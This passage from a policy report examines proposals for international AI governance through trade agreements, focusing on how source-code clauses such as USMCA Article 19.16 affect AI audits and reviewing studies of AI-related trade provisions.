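António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, and OpenAI's Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever have called for a central body similar to the IAEA. It could have its own inspectors and a permanent mandate, so its work would not depend on what a summit host put on the agenda. The G7 leaders' texts from Évian left out a process that the G7 itself had started, which gives this argument some support. But the OECD's reporting framework continued anyway, showing the kind of resilience that Kerry and colleagues expected from a network.

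Work in the broader international bodies has not made a central regulator look more likely. In July 2026 the UN brought all 193 member states together for its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. In the consultations beforehand, governments ranked building countries' AI capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first. The dialogue is mandated to meet only once more, and the co-chairs of its scientific panel declined to recommend policies. China is setting up its own body, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Twenty-nine countries have signed its founding agreement, and participants in the FCAI's dialogue noted that none of them was Western. A central regulator for foundation models would need both the United States and China, so Meltzer is probably right that a network is the most governments can build for now, but he has not shown that a network could make an unwilling developer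 disclose anything.

### Where this left trade agreements

Trade agreements became a small part of Meltzer's argument. In the Hinrich essay they are one venue among many, and he cites two Asia-Pacific agreements that also appear in his 2023 report but proposes no new commitments. He and Triolo do not mention trade agreements. In 2025 Kerry and colleagues gave them a short paragraph, conceding that they had been "limited so far" in addressing AI and insisting that digital trade talks should always include AI.

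The two FCAI briefings from 2026 do not propose AI clauses for trade agreements either, although participants in the April dialogue wanted common procedures that would let countries recognise each other's assessments. Meltzer, who had left for Amazon Web Services after editing Brookings' *USMCA Forward 2026*, is not an author of either briefing, so they are evidence of how the forum's thinking has developed, but not necessarily his own.

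The introduction to the previous year's edition suggested that the United States, Mexico and Canada use the 2026 review of the USMCA to assess whether their AI rules were compatible and to align their export controls. On 1 July 2026 the United States declined to renew the agreement, according to Brookings' *USMCA fails to renew—but it’s not over yet* (2026). The agreement now goes to annual reviews and will expire in 2036 unless all three countries agree to extend it. They could still take up AI at one of those reviews, but they would also be arguing about whether to keep the treaty.

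## How was the proposal received, and have trade agreements followed it?

Few people seem to have responded directly to Meltzer's report, and governments have put little of it into trade agreements so far. Three weeks before he published it, the United States withdrew its support at the WTO for several of the digital trade rules he was building on. Since then, the main debate has been over whether one of those rules, which bans governments from demanding source code, stops them from checking AI systems properly.

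### Direct responses

The Washington International Trade Association, a forum for trade specialists, reposted the executive summary of Meltzer's report without comment. This gave people who work on trade policy a chance to see it, but is not evidence of what they thought of the proposal.

Keun Lee's two-page *Comment on "The impact of foundational AI on international trade"* (2024) replied to the companion article on Asia in the same journal, the *Asian Economic Policy Review*. Because it addresses the article, it is at best indirect evidence of how economists received the treaty proposals in the report.

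Later researchers have made more use of Meltzer's older work than of his 2023 report. Sisto and van der Marel, in *The Trade Effects of AI Provisions in PTAs*, a 2025 study from the Brussels think tank ECIPE, relied partly on his 2018 paper to decide which treaty provisions count as related to AI. Khorana and Mahate (2026), in *Rule-Makers, Rule-Takers, and Domestic Regulatory Space*, scored the AI-related provisions of 16 trade agreements but did not list the 2023 report in their references.

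### The dispute over source code

Critics of source code rules object to a clause that many trade agreements already contained. They are not responding to Meltzer, who does not list the clause among his new commitments. The dispute still affects his plan. He considers the existing clauses helpful, because control of the source code can determine who controls a model, and governments would probably put his AI commitments in the same digital trade chapters.

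Under the USMCA clause, Article 19.16 in the Government of Canada's *Canada-United States-Mexico Agreement (CUSMA)*, "No Party shall require the transfer of, or access to, a source code" owned by a person of another party as a condition for importing, distributing, selling or using the software. The ban extends to algorithms expressed in the code and to products that contain the software. Under an exception in the second paragraph, regulators and courts can order a company to preserve the code and make it available for "a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding", with safeguards against unauthorised disclosure.

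In *AI Governance and the Future of Digital Trade Policy*, a brief from Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government, Jones, Collins and colleagues (2024) argue that clauses like this obstruct AI audits. In a "black-box" test, auditors can only give a system inputs and study its outputs. With "white-box" access, they can examine its inner workings, such as its weights (the numbers a model learns in training). They may also want the code, the training data and the developer's own test results. More access allows a more thorough audit, but developers worry about trade secrets and bad publicity, so auditors are usually limited to black-box tests. A weak audit can do harm by persuading people to trust a system that nobody has examined closely. Jones and colleagues conclude that the law must compel developers to give access, and a source code clause limits its power to do so.

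The clause's scope is also unclear. The agreements typically leave "source code" undefined, and Jones and colleagues report that computer scientists have no settled definition either. A broad reading could include training data. Even a fairly narrow one might include APIs, which would make even black-box testing difficult, because outside testers reach a model through them. The question is harder for foundation models because their behaviour depends heavily on their weights. According to the *USMCA Joint Review Tracker / Digital Trade* (2026), kept by ICPA, an association of trade compliance professionals, Article 19.16 does not expressly address weights or training data.

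Jones and colleagues also doubt that the clauses protect companies much. The governments that used to force foreign companies to hand over their technology have not signed treaties with these clauses. A company can sue under trade secrets law, but it normally cannot invoke a treaty clause itself. These are good reasons not to expect much from the clauses, although they might still discourage a government that has signed from starting to force companies to hand over technology.

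According to Jones and colleagues, the EU had to scale back its plans while drafting the AI Act to keep them consistent with the source code commitments in its trade agreements.

Negotiators have responded to such concerns by widening the exceptions, and New Zealand has stopped agreeing to the clause at all:

| Agreement | Access to source code | Room for routine checks before release |
|---|---|---|
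| CPTPP | Governments may require changes to the code so that it complies with the law, but the exception does not mention access | Very little |
| USMCA | Regulators and courts may require the code for a specific investigation or similar proceeding | Little |
| UK-Ukraine digital trade agreement | "Designated" conformity assessment bodies may require it too, and the investigation need not be "specific" | More, but the agreement does not define these bodies |
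| UK-Singapore DEA | The exception also covers monitoring of compliance with codes of conduct and standards | More |
| New Zealand-UK FTA | No source code clause | No limit from such a clause |

The last two rows matter most for Meltzer's plan. An exception like the one in the UK-Singapore agreement would suit a treaty that adopted the G7's code of conduct, because governments could ask for source code when checking whether developers complied. The New Zealand-UK FTA, which he thought went furthest on AI, has no source code clause, so countries can make AI commitments without one.

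### Does the exception leave room for testing?

Meltzer gives the usual reply to the critics, that the agreements balance the ban against regulators' needs. He cites the USMCA's exception for specific investigations.

This is a good answer for models already on the market, where a regulator can open an investigation and demand the code if, for example, a woman complains that a hiring tool rejected her because of her sex. But a law requiring every developer to submit its code before release is poorly served by it. Such a law would make access a condition of sale, which the first paragraph of Article 19.16 forbids, and would apply to all developers rather than to a specific case. Jones and colleagues report the same criticism of US agreements, which grant access case by case and leave no room for oversight in advance.

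A government could argue that each review before release is itself a specific "inspection" or "examination". ICPA has found no completed panel report on the USMCA's digital trade chapter, so it is hard to say whether that argument would succeed. The government could also invoke the general exceptions in most trade agreements, but Jones and colleagues cite legal scholars who think those would justify demands for source code only in exceptional cases, such as a high risk to public order or health.

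However, many useful tests before release do not need the source code. Testers can use an API to ask a model for bomb-making instructions or to compare its answers about men and women. If "source code" does not include APIs, the treaty does not restrict these tests, and the clause mainly hinders the deepest audits.

A source code clause like the USMCA's would be an obstacle to Meltzer's own proposals. He expects models to be assessed before release, and he wants countries to recognise foreign audits, including audits of a model and its training data. If a treaty combined those commitments with the USMCA's clause, governments would promise to accept foreign audits while limiting what their own auditors could require. The drafters would need a broader exception, at least as wide as the one in the UK-Ukraine agreement.

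Jones and colleagues would prefer that governments drop the source code clause and adapt the trade secrets articles already in their agreements to forbid only disclosure "contrary to honest commercial practices". Companies would then have to enforce their rights in foreign courts, which can be difficult. If governments keep the clause, Jones and colleagues would define source code narrowly, explicitly exclude APIs, and extend the exceptions to private auditors, consumer groups and workers' representatives. They also suggest a general exemption for AI regulation, modelled on the one for privacy in the EU's agreement with New Zealand.

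Trade agreements typically exclude government purchasing from the digital trade chapter, so a ministry buying an AI system can insist on seeing the source code. The source code clause would therefore mostly not interfere with Meltzer's aim of having governments use their contracts to encourage responsible AI. But Jones and colleagues warn that the exclusion may not cover a private contractor running a public service, or a model that reaches the ministry through several suppliers.

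The dispute has since moved to the review of the USMCA. The consumer group Public Citizen, in its *Comment to USTR on USMCA Review* (2025), objected that Article 19.16 limits governments' power to require disclosure, and called for reworking the digital trade provisions. BSA, which represents software companies, wanted the agreement to keep its ban on forced disclosure of source code and algorithms. In July 2026 the US senator Elizabeth Warren accused AI companies of trying to use the agreement to curb oversight, according to Reuters' *Warren accuses AI firms of trying to curb oversight in trade accord* (2026). ICPA has found no formal proposal from the three governments on AI source code, model weights or training data.

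### The change in US policy

Until October 2023, the United States was a leading advocate of these rules. CSIS's *USTR Upends U.S. Negotiating Position on Cross-Border Data Flows* describes three long-standing American aims: protecting cross-border data flows, prohibiting data localisation, and stopping foreign governments from forcing companies to disclose source code. The United States had most recently negotiated these rules in its digital trade agreement with Japan.

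On 25 October 2023, the United States withdrew support for its own proposals on all three subjects in e-commerce talks among 90 WTO members, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *USTR Reverses Course on WTO Digital Trade Talks* (2023). The US Trade Representative's office said it wanted "to provide enough policy space" for debate. Murphy (2023), who headed international policy at the US Chamber of Commerce, quoted this explanation and attacked the decision, which he expected to hurt American companies and workers quickly.

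The decision did not change agreements already in force, so Article 19.16 still binds the United States. But it weakened the basis for Meltzer's proposal. In his report, published three weeks later, Meltzer still said the WTO talks could produce commitments on data flows, localisation and source code. He also thought such commitments left governments enough freedom to regulate, but the US government was no longer sure of that.

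New Zealand dropped source code clauses for a different reason. The Waitangi Tribunal, which hears Māori claims against the government, found that the CPTPP's clause did not adequately address Māori concerns about biased assumptions in algorithms and training data. The EU, the UK, Australia, Singapore and Japan still include source code clauses, with revised wording.

In 2025 and 2026, US trade pressure on digital matters mostly targeted foreign taxes and regulations that affect American companies. In June 2025, during wider trade negotiations, Canada announced that it would rescind its digital services tax, which fell mainly on large American firms. The repeal became law on 26 March 2026. The United States secured the repeal without taking the dispute to a panel, which suggests that bargaining power can matter more than the wording of a digital trade chapter.

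AI governance has hardly featured in the official talks. In a joint statement from their July 2026 meeting, American and Mexican negotiators listed topics including electronic payment services, cars, steel and agriculture. Talks between the United States and Canada have been suspended since August 2026. Reports partly blamed American objections to Canadian rules on streaming services, though US officials dispute this.

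Canada has identified AI as an area where the USMCA may need to adapt, and it may soon test the agreement's source code provision, Article 19.16. From July to September 2026, the Canadian government consulted the public on labelling AI-generated content, tracking serious AI incidents and monitoring AI agents. Canada could probably require labelling or incident reporting without breaching the article, since neither need involve source code. However, ICPA expects AI transparency rules to raise questions under it.

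### New commitments since the report

At the WTO's ministerial conference in March 2026, members let a long-standing moratorium on customs duties for electronic transmissions lapse. Sixty-seven members adopted an interim route towards an E-Commerce Agreement. Some of them also promised one another not to charge such duties from 8 May 2026.

Meltzer expected roughly this outcome at the WTO, where the full membership could not agree and a smaller group went ahead. But a promise not to tax downloads does not help governments agree on how to test a model or who may audit it.

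In 2024, the UK joined the CPTPP and South Korea joined the DEPA, which has a best-endeavour clause on AI. Both agreements predate Meltzer's report, and neither accession added a duty to use international AI standards, base rules on risk assessments or recognise foreign audits. By joining the CPTPP, the UK accepted the narrowest source code exception in the table above, although its negotiators had already secured broader ones in other treaties. Jones and colleagues urged the government to use the CPTPP's coming review to renegotiate the exception.

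The July 2026 review of the USMCA left its digital trade chapter unchanged. The review could have been an early test of Meltzer's ideas, because foundation models had spread by then and one member country had raised the subject of AI.

### How binding are the existing provisions?

Khorana and Mahate studied 16 agreements involving 50 countries and scored their provisions in five areas that affect AI: privacy, cross-border data flows, the location of data and servers, open government data, and domestic data infrastructure. In each area, an agreement could earn up to five points for the structure of the provision (from a footnote to a whole chapter), five for its location in the treaty, and five for the strength of the commitment. The maximum total was 75.

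The USMCA, for example, scores 12 points for privacy and 14 each for data flows and server location. It scores zero in the other two areas, for a total of 40 out of 75, or 53%. The median is also 53%, and the average is 40%.

The abstract states that rules on data flows and localisation are binding much more often than those on open government data and infrastructure. The coding of each agreement supports that in part:

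| Area | Agreements with a provision | Agreements with a full obligation | Average strength, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-border data flows | 16 | 10 | 3.94 |
| Privacy | 12 | 9 | 4.25 |
| Location of data and servers | 7 | 7 | 5.00 |
| Open government data | 4 | 4 | 5.00 |
| Domestic data infrastructure | 1 | 0 | 2.00 |

Data-flow rules are the most common, and more agreements make them mandatory than any other kind. But nearly as many agreements have mandatory privacy rules, and data-flow rules are weaker on average than rules on privacy, server location or open data.

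Some of the scores are also debatable. Under the DEPA, parties "shall endeavour" to publish open government data. That wording should earn four points for strength on Khorana and Mahate's own scale, but they gave it five. They record no open-data provision in the USMCA, although Article 19.18 covers the subject. They give RCEP's ban on requiring local servers full marks for strength, even though a footnote lets each government decide when an exception is necessary. These problems do not overturn the general pattern, but small differences between the averages mean little.

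Khorana and Mahate argue that governments first bring a subject into the main text of their agreements and make it binding later. This would fit Meltzer's hope that voluntary cooperation would become firm commitments. However, the softer agreements in the sample come largely from Southeast Asia, and the firmer ones from countries such as Australia, Japan and the UK. The difference may reflect what each group of governments wants, in which case the softer clauses might not become binding.

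The study also cannot show whether negotiators followed Meltzer's advice, because all 16 texts predate his report and none of the five areas covers AI testing, audits or safety duties. A government could score highly by letting data leave the country while doing nothing about the risks of models trained on that data.

### Do non-binding clauses achieve anything?

Sisto and van der Marel asked whether soft (non-binding) clauses increase trade. They found 537 AI-related provisions in 137 agreements and classified 40% of the provisions as non-binding. Their broad definition of "AI-related" includes data rules, intellectual property and customs duties on digital goods. All the provisions on customs duties were binding. Soft wording was more common in newer areas such as data innovation, technical standards and mutual recognition, which are close to the subjects where Meltzer wanted firmer commitments.

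To estimate the effects, they used a gravity model, a standard method for explaining how much pairs of countries trade. They focused on industries where the share of European firms using AI was at or above the median, according to a 2021 survey. The model allowed for changes in each country's total exports and imports, lasting ties between each pair of countries, and a steady trend in their trade. They tested whether pairs whose agreements had more AI-related provisions traded more in those industries.

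Sisto and van der Marel associate binding provisions in trade agreements with about 13.2% more trade and non-binding ones with about 11.8% more. Binding provisions seemed to matter most for customs duties and data protection, and non-binding ones for data flows and the newer subjects. Non-binding provisions may help because officials who meet regularly to discuss standards remove obstacles that no treaty clause could have specified in advance.

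The evidence is fairly weak, though. Both estimates are significant only at the 10% level, a lenient threshold. They held up when the researchers used data from every fourth year, but lost significance when the researchers added earlier or later values of the provisions to check the timing. Countries that expect their digital trade to grow may also be more inclined to sign such clauses, which the model only partly corrects for.

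The trade data end in 2020, before the New Zealand-UK FTA and before ChatGPT, so the estimates provide little evidence about clauses written for foundation models. They also measure trade, not risk. A clause on shared standards could increase exports of hiring software without making it fairer. If the estimates are roughly right, governments could get most of the commercial benefit from soft clauses, and the case for making Meltzer's commitments binding would rest mainly on whether they make AI safer.
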